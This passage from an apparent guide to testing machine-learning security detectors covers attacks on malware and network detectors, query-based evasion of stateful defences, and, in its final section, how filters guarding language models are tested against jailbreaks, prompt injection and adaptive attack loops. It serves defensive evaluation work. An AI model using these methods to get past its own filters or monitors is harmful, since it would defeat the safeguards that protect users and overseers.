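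The first version of the paper splits the task into four stages, which show where the agents failed. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running in a usable form and obtained a gradient for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 and PGD on 11. In one case, the agent replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the image's pixels, which was useless for an attack. When a gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, the agent never found a fix. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of a programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not contain.

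Some of the defences had published attacks that the models might have seen in training. This probably didn't inflate the scores much, since giving an agent the attack paper did not significantly improve its results. The researchers warn that a successful attack in the benchmark does not conclusively refute the original defence, because they may have used a simplified version or poor settings.

All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and current agents would probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote white-box attacks for use on language models, and these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods, although few of the ideas were new. The agents started with a library of working attacks and a program that scored each new one, so they skipped the early stages at which most attempts on AutoAdvExBench failed. The result is therefore better evidence that agents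 can improve an attack than that they can work out how to attack an unfamiliar defence.

Software that only looks for masking has a narrower task, but its accuracy is also uncertain. Talluri reports that his tool was right in 92% of the cases it flagged. Nobody else has checked that figure, and it doesn't measure how many cases the tool missed. A missed case is more dangerous than a false alarm because the tester goes on to trust an inflated score.

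An agent's success is easy to verify by running the altered inputs through the defence. But if an agent fails to break the attachment detector, it may never have obtained a usable gradient. The tester can check this by planting examples and running the agent's attack on them, as they would for an attack written by a person.

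## Testing with real files and network traffic

Most of the attacks in the last two sections change the numbers that a model receives. For an image classifier, this is almost the same as changing the image, because the numbers are the pixels. But an attacker has to send the attachment detector a file, so a tester who finds a list of features that the detector labels benign still has to show that some working malicious file has those features.

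Researchers call the set of possible feature lists the feature space. The problem space is the set of real objects, such as files, packets or web pages.

### From features back to a file

Although a file's features are easy to compute, it is hard to construct a file that has a given list of features. Many files can share one list, and some lists match no file, so the mapping has no inverse. It usually has no gradient either, because a file changes in whole steps, such as gaining an object or losing a line of code, and a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. An image classifier's inner features also have no inverse, but the gradient can be computed all the way back to the pixels, so PGD can alter the image directly. For a PDF or a program, the gradient can be computed only back to the features.

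*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four conditions that the designer of an attack on real objects should state in advance.

- Available transformations: the kinds of change the attacker can make, for example adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics: the altered object must still do what the original did. No program can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically, so the researchers define equivalence by a set of tests. Two files are equivalent if they give the same result on every test in the set.
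- Plausibility: the object must look genuine to a person who inspects it. This often takes human judges, such as developers who say whether altered source code looks handwritten.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the changes must survive whatever happens to the object before the model sees it, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

The last condition keeps a tester from relying on quirks of one detector. Pierazzi and colleagues cite an attack on PDF detectors which revealed that the presence of fonts strongly influenced the verdict, although fonts don't make a file malicious. Such a feature is easy for an attacker to exploit and for a defender to remove. Their formal version of the condition requires preprocessing to leave the altered object unchanged. This is stricter than an attacker needs, since a file could still evade the detector after a filter had changed it.

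### Side effects in a toy detector

An attacker who wants to change one feature often has to change others as well. A new call to a system function, for example, needs valid arguments and perhaps an imported library, and these have features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra changes side-effect features. If x is the original list of features, δ the intended change and η the side effects, then

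features of the altered file = x + δ + η

The side effects don't follow the gradient, so they may raise or lower the score. The same addition can also have different side effects in different files, and the attacker usually has to build the file to find out what they are.

Suppose a toy version of the attachment detector has five yes-or-no features. It adds up the weights of the features that are present and flags the file if the total is above 2.

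| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Contains a script | 2 |
| Contains a script that runs when the file opens | 1 |
| Contains a form | −1.5 |
| Contains a web link | 0.8 |
| Has more than ten pages | −0.4 |

One malicious file has a script that runs on opening and none of the last three features, so it scores 3. If the attacker could change any single feature, the best choice would be to switch off "contains a script", which lowers the score to 1. But no real file can match the resulting list, because a file can't have a script that runs on opening without containing a script. If the attacker removed the script altogether, the result would be a real file, but it would no longer do any harm.

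The next best change is to add a form (δ), which should bring the score down to 1.5. But if every form in this format has to send its answers to a web address, the real file also gains a link (η) and scores 2.3, so the detector still flags it.

A malicious file that already contains a link, and whose script runs only when the reader clicks on something, scores 2.8. Adding the same form has no side effect on this file, and the score drops to 1.3.

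The file with the automatic script can also evade the detector, scoring 1.9 if the attacker adds both pages and a form. An attacker who picked the best feature change and then used the nearest real file would have stopped at 2.3 and missed this evasion. A search through combinations of real changes would have found it.

### When a real attack exists

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the real object can exist only if an attack on its features exists, provided that the limits on the feature attack allow everything a real change could do. This holds because the features of any altered file that evades the detector are themselves a successful feature-space attack. They also prove that a real attack must exist if a feature-space attack exists and the attacker can produce every permitted combination of features exactly. An attacker needs much less control than this. In the toy example,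 nobody can add a form to a file with no links without also adding a link, yet an evading file exists.

The necessary condition can save a tester a lot of work. If the attacker can add features to the toy file but not remove any, the file's score cannot fall below 3 − 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. If the threshold were 1, no addition could get the file past the detector, and the tester would not need to build any altered files.

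This reasoning holds only if the answer in the feature space is exact and the limits are loose enough to include the changes that real edits make. A budget of 0.1 per feature is too tight, because one real edit can change a feature by far more.

### An attack on Android apps

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack on DREBIN, an Android malware detector that records which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains. DREBIN is a linear model, not a deep network, but earlier work had found that it matched the best detectors of the time when retrained often. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features.

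The data consisted of 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. The researchers split them at random into training and test sets, so that changes in malware over time would not affect the result. Their attacker knew everything about the detector and changed apps only by adding code that was taken from benign apps and would never run. The table shows the version of the attack that stopped as soon as the detector's classification changed. The percentages in the second and last rows are calculated from the paper's counts.

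| | DREBIN | Hardened version |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious apps in the test set | 5,952 | 5,952 |
| Detected before the attack | 5,330 (89.5%) | 4,108 (69.0%) |
| Share of attacked apps that the software managed to rebuild | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| Share of rebuilt apps that evaded detection | 100% | 100% |
| True positive rate under attack, if failed rebuilds count as detections | 9.4% | 13.5% |

The reported success rate was 100% because the researchers excluded apps that crashed their code-rewriting software. They attributed the crashes to bugs, so it is fair not to count them as successes for the detector. But crashes became more common as the attacker's goal became harder, reaching 26.7% when the attacker needed the hardened detector to confidently classify an app as benign. An attacker using the same software would have run into the same crashes.

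Altering an app took less than 100 seconds in most cases and never more than about 33 minutes.

The hardened version forced the attacker to change more features, but general statistics of the altered apps were much the same for both detectors, and the vast majority fell within the normal range for benign apps. One piece of borrowed code can add many features at once, so the number of features changed is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. The original evaluation of Sec-SVM used such a measure, and Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that it overestimated the defence's robustness.

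### Can feature-space tests replace real ones?

Tests on real files take a lot of computing time. Li and colleagues studied detectors that operators retrain as malware changes. One defence needed altered versions of the older malware in the training set, and producing them took 17.7 hours per monthly update, even with 30 parallel processes. A defence based on PGD took under an hour in total. Hardly anyone would need the slower test if robustness to PGD carried over to real files.

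Their detector turns the bytes of a Windows program into an image and classifies the image with a deep network. Each month they trained it on 500 newly labelled files and tested it on the following month's malware. They trained some versions on images altered by PGD and others on real programs altered by MalGuise, an attack that changes a program's control flow (the order in which its instructions run) while preserving what the program does. Then they ran both attacks on every version, with thresholds set for false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The attack success rates below are averages over five months and all three thresholds.

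| Training | PGD, budget 2/255 | PGD, budget 8/255 | Altered programs | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD, budget 2/255 | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| PGD, budget 8/255 | 1.2% | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Altered programs from the latest month | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |

The version trained on altered programs was the best of the four against such programs, and it detected almost as much unaltered malware as the undefended version. A tester who ran only PGD would reject it as useless and choose one of the PGD-trained versions.

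The drop from 12.9% to 10.2% is too small to count as a benefit of PGD training. The monthly success rates had standard deviations of about 7 to 13 percentage points for the undefended and PGD-trained versions in the table. At false positive rates of 1% and 2%, almost none of the six PGD-trained versions did better than the undefended one, and some did worse.

The two attacks differ in their access to the model as well as in the kind of change they make, which weakens the comparison. PGD had full access, while MalGuise had only the model's scores. A white-box attack on real programs would help separate the effects of these two differences. The tests also used few files, from 54 in one month at the strictest threshold to 541 in another at the loosest. Even so, in both this comparison and the Android experiment, a defence that looked strong in the feature space gave little or no protection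 against altered software.

### Recorded effects of real changes

A compromise is to use only changes an attacker could really make, but record each change's effect on the features once and reuse the record. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues did this in *REPLICANT* (2026) with thousands of code fragments from benign Android apps. They simulated each attack by combining the recorded effects with a malicious app's features, without rebuilding the app. This was fast enough for 379,680 attack evaluations.

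The method assumes that a fragment has the same effect wherever the attacker puts it and that the altered app would work. Side effects can differ between apps, and the software in the earlier Android experiment failed to rebuild at least a tenth of them. Success rates calculated from recorded effects may therefore be somewhat too high.

The new attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. It practises on a stand-in detector, learning which fragment to add next and when to submit the app. When it attacks the real target, it receives only the verdict. It evaded detection 78.8% of the time within 20 submissions, averaged over seven detectors, three sets of features and many choices of stand-in. Three earlier attacks, given the same fragments, succeeded between 56.6% and 65.2% of the time.

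DEEPSEC's developers tested defences on examples made to fool an undefended model. McFadden and colleagues measured how many evasions this kind of shortcut misses. Of the apps altered to fool the stand-in model, only 43.3% evaded the target when sent to it without further changes. A test that reused those apps would have missed nearly half of the evasions that the learned attack found by adapting to the target.

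They also used the attack to harden a detector. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new white-box version of the attack against the detector, collected the altered samples that evaded it, and retrained the detector on them. For comparison, they hardened other detectors with Pierazzi and colleagues' attack. The table shows average success rates for white-box attacks after hardening.

| Attack used in the test | Hardened with the learned attack | Hardened with the 2019 attack |
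|---|---|---|
| Learned attack | 9.9% | 62.4% |
| 2019 attack | 16.3% | 35.6% |

Using realistic changes does not by itself make a defence general. The 2019 attack always adds whichever fragment seems to help most, so it keeps reusing the same few, and the detector learns to handle those. The learned attack tries many more combinations during its training. Hardening the detectors with the learned attack lowered their average F1 score from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month of testing. F1 combines the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are correct.

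Even the better defence depended on the defender knowing what the attacker could do. In another experiment, the researchers hardened detectors using only half the fragments. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 91.3% for an attacker who had all the fragments.

Retraining can also undo the protection. McFadden and colleagues followed hardened detectors over three years, using an attack that was trained on the original, unhardened detectors and never adapted. It succeeded only 0.1% of the time, but that reflects the outdated attack more than the detectors' strength, since an attack trained against hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time. When monthly updates used only ordinary new samples, the outdated attack's success rate was 19.4%. Including altered malware in each update kept it at 0.6%. A robustness result for the attachment detector therefore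 applies only to the version tested, and the tester should repeat the test after each retraining.

### What a low success rate can mean

An attack on a real file can fail because the malware has no working variant that the detector labels benign. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) shows that this is possible, and that even when such variants exist, no fixed number of attempts is sure to find one for every file and every detector. It doesn't establish how often either situation occurs with real detectors.

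When an attack fails, the tester usually can't tell whether no working version evades the detector, whether one exists but requires a kind of change the tester didn't include, or whether the search missed one it could have reached. The toy detector shows how much the list of changes matters. If the tester's software can add forms but not pages, it gets one of the two malicious files past the detector, a success rate of 50%. If it can add pages too, it gets both past the same detector, a rate of 100%.

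The 12.9% success rate against the undefended Windows detector is hard to interpret for this reason. Li and colleagues ran the same attack on MalConv, which reads a program's bytes directly, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time at a false positive rate of 1%. They suggest that their own detector responds mainly to an image's overall pattern, so small local changes barely affect its output and give the attack little information to guide its search. The detector may really be robust to this kind of change, but the search had only 40 attempts at each of six stages and could enlarge a file by at most 5%, and the study tried no other kind of change. PGD's 100% success shows that images the detector labels benign lie very close to those of the malware, but nobody knows how many of these images correspond to working programs.

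A detector can score perfectly because of the list of changes the test allows. Some developers have built detectors whose scores never fall when a feature is added, so an attack that only adds features cannot succeed. This guarantee, discussed in the section on proofs, does not cover attackers who can also remove or rewrite parts of a file. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, a Windows detector of this type had many false positives and lost 13% of its detection rate on average.

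The tester can find out how much a result depends on the list of changes by choosing from it at random. In the tests by McFadden and colleagues, random choice succeeded 59.4% of the time, about as often as two of the three earlier attacks, so the fragments themselves accounted for much of the success. The tester can also start with a few kinds of change and add the others one at a time. If the success rate is still rising when the last kind is added, a real attacker with a longer list would probably do better.

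### Network traffic

Intrusion detectors often work from summaries of a connection, such as the number of packets, the total bytes and the average packet size. These numbers depend on one another. Suppose a malicious connection has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, an average of 500 bytes per packet. A feature-space attack might lower the average to 400 without changing the other two numbers, but no connection can have that combination of values.

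An attacker who has to send all the original data could lower the average packet size by adding small packets. Three 60-byte packets would lower it from 500 bytes to about 398, but they would also raise the connection's packet count from 10 to 13 and its total size from 5,000 bytes to 5,180, and might make it last longer. The detector may use any of these side effects. Part of the traffic also consists of the other computer's replies, which the attacker can influence but not set directly.

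*CARE*, a platform for testing security detectors (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024), uses remapping functions to adjust an altered list of features so that it could belong to a real object. It covers 12 detectors, 15 attacks and 8 defences, with data on network intrusions, encrypted malware traffic, malware and spam. Zhang and colleagues found that neither combining several models nor existing ways of training on several attacks at once guaranteed more robustness against attackers who adapt.

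Remapping removes impossible combinations of features, but it doesn't produce traffic. A consistent list of features can still describe a connection on which the intrusion would fail. To find out, the tester has to send the altered traffic to a test network, check that the intrusion still works, and recompute the features from the recorded packets. Zhang and colleagues describe an end-to-end attack that produces real objects, but it was on malware detectors.

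### Confirming that an altered sample still works

Researchers have checked altered software in several ways, which Pierazzi and colleagues compare.

| What the attack changed | How the researchers checked that it still worked |
|---|---|
| Structure of PDF malware | Ran it in a sandbox, an isolated test computer, and looked for the malicious network activity |
| Extra bytes in Windows programs | Argued that the added bytes leave the original code unaffected |
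| Extra system calls in Windows programs | Monitored the programs and compared the original calls and the values they returned |
| Code moved or added within Android apps | Installed and ran each app |
| Benign code added to Android malware | Ensured that the added code never runs, then installed and started each app |

An argument that a program still works because of how the change was designed covers every possible run, but it assumes that the software making the change has no bugs. Running the altered file tests the actual result, but only under the conditions of that run, so it makes sense to do both. The run should also check for the malicious behaviour itself, because an app can start normally after its malicious part has stopped working. Pierazzi and colleagues describe their run as a smoke test, since they could not explore every path through each app. Li and colleagues rely on the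 design of MalGuise's changes and report no runs of the altered programs.

For the attachment detector, the tester could proceed as follows.

1. Run each unaltered malicious file in the sandbox and record what it does. Set aside any file that shows no malicious behaviour, because it can't serve as a comparison.
2. When the attack produces a version that evades the detector, run that version under the same conditions and compare the behaviour.
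3. If the malicious behaviour is missing, reject that version and let the attack continue.
4. Pass the working version through the mail system's other processing and check the detector's verdict again.
5. Report how many files dropped out at each step.

In the earlier example, an attack got 300 of the 950 detected files past the detector, which left a true positive rate of 65%. If 60 of the 300 no longer work, the true positive rate under attack is 71%, and the attack success rate is 25.3% instead of 31.6%. If the attack stopped at the first evading version of each file, 25.3% may be too low, because a longer search might have found working versions of some of the 60. The attack should therefore check whether files still work during the search, not after it.

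The error can be much larger than this. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an earlier attack on Android detectors that broke most of the apps it altered, on average after ten or more changes. Evading the hardened version of DREBIN took more than 50 feature changes on average. If broken apps evade detection as often as working ones, counting them would have more than doubled the earlier attack's success rate.

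Attempts in which the tester's software fails to produce a file need a separate count. Counting them as detections makes the detector look better than it is, and leaving them out without saying so hides how often the attack failed to produce a file.

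## Testing against an attacker who can only submit inputs

Most of the attacks described so far assume that the attacker has a copy of the model. An attacker with only an email account can still send files to the attachment detector and see what happens to them. A white-box test is still the better way to find out whether files that evade the detector exist, but it doesn't show how hard it would be for an outsider to find one. That depends on what the attacker can learn from the system's replies and on how the system handles senders who keep submitting malware.

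### Scores, labels or nothing

If the system returns its score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by experiment. With the earlier linear score, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, so the first entry of the gradient is 0.02/0.01 = 2. Finding the whole gradient takes one query for the original input and one for each feature, or four in this example. But a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so this method would take more than 150,000 queries for a single step.

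Score-based attacks therefore test a smaller number of random directions. One of them, NES, calculates

estimated gradient = average over random directions u of [ L(x + σu) × u ] / σ

where L is the loss and σ is a small number. Directions that raise the loss get more weight, so the average points roughly along the true gradient, and the attacker can then take the same steps as in PGD. According to Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, NES typically needs about 900 queries to give a small photograph one particular wrong label. Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, needed an average of 63 queries to cause any error in a test by Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*.

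Most small changes to an input leave its label unchanged, so an attacker who sees only the label learns nothing from them. Label-only attacks therefore work at the boundary between labels, where small changes do affect the label. They start from an input that the model already labels benign and move it towards the malicious input until the label flips. By testing small changes near that point, the attacker can work out which way the boundary runs and follow it closer to the malicious input. The first attack of this kind took over 100,000 queries on large photographs (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025, *Rewriting the Budget*). Later ones need a few hundred to a few thousand.

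These methods assume that the attacker can submit any point between two inputs, which is roughly true of images but not of files. The previous section's label-only attack on Android detectors instead chose among changes that could be made to an actual app, and it usually succeeded within 20 submissions.

In a transfer attack, an attacker who can't query the target trains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it and hopes that the result also fools the target. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, point out two drawbacks: the substitute's training data must closely resemble the target's, and building a substitute for a complex model takes a lot of computing. Training the substitute on the target's own verdicts improves it, but requires querying the target. Eykholt and colleagues describe how researchers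 at the security company Kaspersky tested their own malware detector this way, using only its verdicts to train a substitute and produce samples that evaded the original.

### Why flagged queries matter more

A raw query count treats every submission as equally expensive. For a security detector this is wrong, because a harmless file costs almost nothing to send, while a flagged one may cost the sender their account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, propose counting the two separately:

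cost = all queries × cost per query + flagged queries × extra cost per flag

They measured both counts for existing label-only attacks on a classifier of large photographs. The photographs were not malicious, so they counted a query as flagged if the classifier still gave the original label. The table shows the median number of queries needed to reduce the typical change to a set size.

| Attack | Norm | All queries | Flagged |
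|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | L2 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | L-infinity | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | L-infinity | 328 | 244 |

Within each norm, both counts put these attacks in the same order, but redesigning the attacks to avoid flags changes it. Suppose an attacker wants to locate the boundary between a benign input and a malicious one to within a thousandth of the distance. Repeatedly halving the interval takes about 10 queries, and about half of them fall on the malicious side and get flagged. Moving from the benign end in steps of a thousandth can take 1,000 queries, but only the last one gets flagged. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle with the same structure, which is to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible.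 With two eggs, which correspond to two flagged queries, a coarse pass followed by a fine one needs at most about 63 drops.

OPT benefits most from this change because it measures many exact distances to the boundary. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump mostly check which side of the boundary a point is on, and about half of those queries get flagged whatever the attacker does. The original OPT was the least efficient attack in the table, but the redesigned version needs 686 flagged queries, fewer than HopSkipJump's 953. However, the redesign increases OPT's unflagged queries about 350-fold.

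The redesign required far fewer extra queries for RayS. Debenedetti and colleagues tested both versions on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original attack needed 225 queries, and the detector flagged 172 of them. The redesigned attack needed 311, and the detector flagged 79.

### An account that closes after ten flags

Suppose the mail provider closes an account after ten flagged attachments. A new account costs the attacker $2, and each submission costs a tenth of a cent. Borrowing the image results purely for the arithmetic, three attacks would cost:

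| Attack | Submissions | Flags | Accounts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 96 | $194 |
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 498 | $1,006 |
| OPT, redesigned | About 1.7 million | 686 | 69 | About $1,800 |

The redesigned attack uses the fewest accounts but costs the most because it sends so many harmless files. If each submission cost a hundredth as much, the redesigned attack would cost about $155 and HopSkipJump $192. Which attack is cheaper depends on the prices, so Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both counts and letting readers apply their own prices.

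These two attacks are equally good if one flag is as bad for the attacker as about 6,300 ordinary submissions. Debenedetti and colleagues guess from the published rules of Facebook and X that the real number is between 1,000 and 10,000, so either attack could be the better choice. Their redesigned RayS attack is clearly better than the original throughout that range.

Salmani and colleagues object that attacks designed only to avoid flags ignore the burden of making many unflagged queries. In their example, an account on X survives ten violations and can post 2,400 times a day. An attacker who makes 100 flagged queries loses about 10 accounts, but also making a million unflagged queries in one day could require about 400 more. Their method adjusts how cautiously it searches according to how heavily a flagged query is weighted relative to an unflagged one. When that weight is 1,000, the weighted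 query total for simple halving is about 2.5 times that of their search.

A tester can apply this to the attachment detector by switching on the provider's real limits and recording how many submissions, flags and accounts each successful evasion took.

### Defences that remember earlier submissions

Gradient estimation and boundary search both send many slightly different versions of one input. Stateful defences look for this pattern by storing a compact description of each submission and comparing new submissions with the stored descriptions. If a new submission is too similar to an old one, the system refuses to answer or closes the account.

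*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) described an early version that kept a separate record for each account, so an attacker could avoid detection by using several accounts. Two later defences, Blacklight and PIHA, compare submissions across all accounts. Blacklight's developers reported that it stopped every attack they tried, including attacks that randomly rotated or shifted each image to disguise the similarity between submissions.

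Feng and colleagues noticed that an attacker can learn something from each refusal about which inputs the defence classes as similar. They adapted six existing attacks to use this information. The table gives the range of success rates across the six attacks and the range of average query counts for successful attempts.

| Defence and data | Standard attacks | Adapted attacks | Queries, adapted |
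|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, small photographs | 0% | 81–99% | 145–3,302 |
| Blacklight, large photographs | 0% | 38–100% | 173–37,924 |
| PIHA, small photographs | 0–29% | 67–99% | 155–2,811 |
| PIHA, large photographs | 0–28% | 46–100% | 203–29,998 |
| IIoT-SDA, malware | 0–91% | 30–100% | 398–3,924 |

The zeros for Blacklight measured only how it handled attackers who did not account for it. The malware result needs more caution because the attacks altered the grid of numbers the model receives and did not have to produce a working program.

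The defences made attacks more expensive, but not by much. NES needed about 1,500 queries against Blacklight instead of 900. At the prices online image classifiers charge, the extra queries cost the attacker from under $1 to about $18 per adversarial example. Feng and colleagues defeated the 2019 defence, which closes accounts, by spreading the standard attacks over 2 to 21 accounts.

Making the defence stricter also affects innocent users. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, its false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, yet every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of these defences. A longer memory makes the defence more reliable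 but takes more storage, as *AdvQDet* (2024) notes.

More recent defences look at more than the similarity between pairs of queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing queries in pairs is unreliable, because innocent queries can be alike by chance and an attacker can learn to stay just outside a fixed threshold. Lee and colleagues add a second check, which tests whether each query was chosen in response to the classifier's last answer. An attacker's queries are chosen this way, which leaves a pattern in the sequence of scores. Successive frames from a security camera lack this pattern, even though they look alike. Because the second check can identify such innocent sequences, the similarity check can be set to flag more queries.

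Lee and colleagues report detecting every attack sequence, with a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for another leading defence. They also report that their system withstands Feng and colleagues' adapted attacks. But those attacks date from 2023 and target the similarity check, so they test the new check less rigorously than an attack designed for it would. If the 6% rate applied to email senders, a provider that checked 10,000 innocent senders could wrongly accuse up to 600 of them.

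### Should a test limit the attacker's effort?

Athalye and colleagues wrote that it is "not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially". If an attack fails after 1,000 steps but succeeds after 10,000, the defence adds very little protection, because an attacker can rent a fast computer for a day. Developers can also misjudge how much computation an attack needs, as they did when they thought random resizing was impossible to attack.

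Eykholt and colleagues quote that sentence and argue that researchers have taken the idea too far, demanding near-perfect defences while allowing attackers almost anything. They examine a published attack on a model meant to detect improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who somehow has full details of the model. Even the limited-knowledge version assumes that the attacker can see 30% of a week's access requests, or nearly 25,000. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140 requests.

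They also compare a model with a login page, where a password isn't expected to withstand unlimited guesses because the system locks the account after a few failures. In their simulation, Square Attack on an adversarially trained classifier always succeeded when queries were not monitored. A version of Blacklight with a memory of 50 queries detected the attack in 87 of 100 trials. An attacker could nearly always avoid detection by sending enough harmless queries between the attack queries, but this takes longer and requires a good guess at the size of the memory. Eykholt and colleagues argue that even a defence that only slows the attacker gives the operator time to respond. Evtimov and colleagues trace this idea to a 1975 principle of computer security called work factor, which compares the effort of breaking a system with the attacker's resources.

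The two sides are measuring different things. A test with unlimited effort shows whether the model has weaknesses that a capable attacker could find, while a test with limits measures how hard it would be to exploit them in a particular system. A model that does badly on the first test can still be adequate in a system that does well on the second, but only as long as real attackers face those limits.

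There is little reason to limit how much computing attackers do on their own machines in a test, because it costs little and the defender can't see it. The defender can see submissions to the live system, and can count, delay or refuse them. A test of the attachment detector could therefore allow unlimited computing but only ten flagged submissions per account. That limit is part of the defence, so the tester should try to get round it, for instance by using more accounts or a substitute model.

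### Two commercial products

Proofpoint, an email security company, added its spam model's outputs to the headers of the emails it scanned. As Eykholt and colleagues recount, researchers at another company sent a large number of emails, trained a substitute model on the outputs they collected, and used it to design emails that evaded the real detector. The outputs gave them far more information than seeing only whether each email arrived. A test of the model alone would have missed this leak because it was in the surrounding software. The tester of an email detector should read everything the system sends back before assuming that outsiders see only labels.

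The other case involved Cylance, whose antivirus product relied on machine learning. In July 2019 the firm Skylight Cyber announced a simple way to make the product label malware benign. In its post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the firm reported success with all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT/CC, which publishes notices about software flaws, gives the researchers' figure as about 85% and says that Cylance's own tests found 50%. It adds that an attacker would need little effort even at the lower rate.

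Skylight found that the model was strongly biased in favour of a popular video game, which created a way past the detector. SC Media attributes the bias to Cylance's programmers having put some of the game's files on a list of trusted programs, perhaps to prevent false alarms. Testing on ordinary malware would not reveal the bias, since ordinary malware doesn't resemble the game. To find it, a tester would have had to look for benign features that could outweigh the signs of malware.

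The query counts earlier in this section would also have understated the danger, because they measure the work needed for each new input. Skylight's analysis took skill, but afterwards the same trick worked on hundreds of files. Limits on submissions to an online service would not have stopped the researchers, because they studied the product itself.

Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the bypass as "universal". *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019) reports that Cylance had little time to prepare because Skylight had not told the company before publishing. By the end of the month, Cylance said in a statement in CERT/CC's *Cylance Affected* (2019) that it had fully fixed the flaw and sent the update to customers automatically. Neither notice reports an independent test of the repaired model.

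## Testing the filters that guard language models

A filter for a language model is a detector that reads text instead of files. An input filter reads what goes into the model, and an output filter reads what the model writes. Either can block the exchange if it gives the text a score above a threshold. Models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so some output filters compute a new score after each token and can stop an answer partway.

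Filters guard against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who might want help with a chemical weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the model reads.

A successful jailbreak must get past the filter and still get a useful answer from the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested how well a model answered questions under two attacks of a kind that had evaded an older filter. Claude Opus 4, made by the AI company Anthropic, normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level questions correctly, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. A tester therefore has to check the answers, just as the tester of the attachment detector has to run the altered files.

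### Why the tests for images carry over badly

Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, to search for and to evaluate than attacks on image classifiers.

The first difficulty is that "harmful" has no formal definition. A model that repeats a dangerous passage the user just typed produces harmful text but adds no new information. Non-experts also struggle to judge whether instructions for building a bomb would work.

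There is no natural budget, or limit on how much an attacker may change the input, for these filters either. In image classification, researchers limit the change so that the correct label stays the same, since a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. A forbidden answer from a language model is forbidden however the request is written, so researchers almost never limit the request. As a result, they can't plot robust accuracy against a budget, and two studies that both report an attack success rate may have allowed attackers to do very different things.

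Gradients help attackers much less with text than with images. PGD changes each pixel slightly, but an attacker can only replace a word, and the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a replacement. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues note in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that one standard gradient attack takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens. Rando and colleagues describe this kind of search as close to random, and say that people still find worse failures than programs do. A failed gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that a text filter is robust.

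Companies update deployed models and filters without announcing it. A researcher who repeats a test and gets a different result may not know whether the model, a filter or something else has changed.

Guarding a language model might be easier in one respect than defending an image classifier, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, rather than label every picture correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take so many forms that it is hard to define which outputs are forbidden, or to test that the model never produces them. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see little improvement in the worst case.

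Tests of prompt injection partly avoid the problem of defining harm. If the hidden instruction is to send an email to a stranger, a program can check whether the model sent it.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In work separate from the Gmail study, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences for language models. Three relied on extra instructions to the model, three on training it against known attacks, four on filters, and two on a secret the attacker was not supposed to know.

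All the attacks used the same loop, which was to propose some texts, score the results, keep the best and use them to propose more. There were four families:

- Gradient attacks use the model's gradient to choose which tokens to replace.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better attacks.
- Evolutionary search has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts.
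- Human attackers write and revise the texts themselves.

The researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to beat each defence, allowed plenty of computing, and checked the successes by hand.

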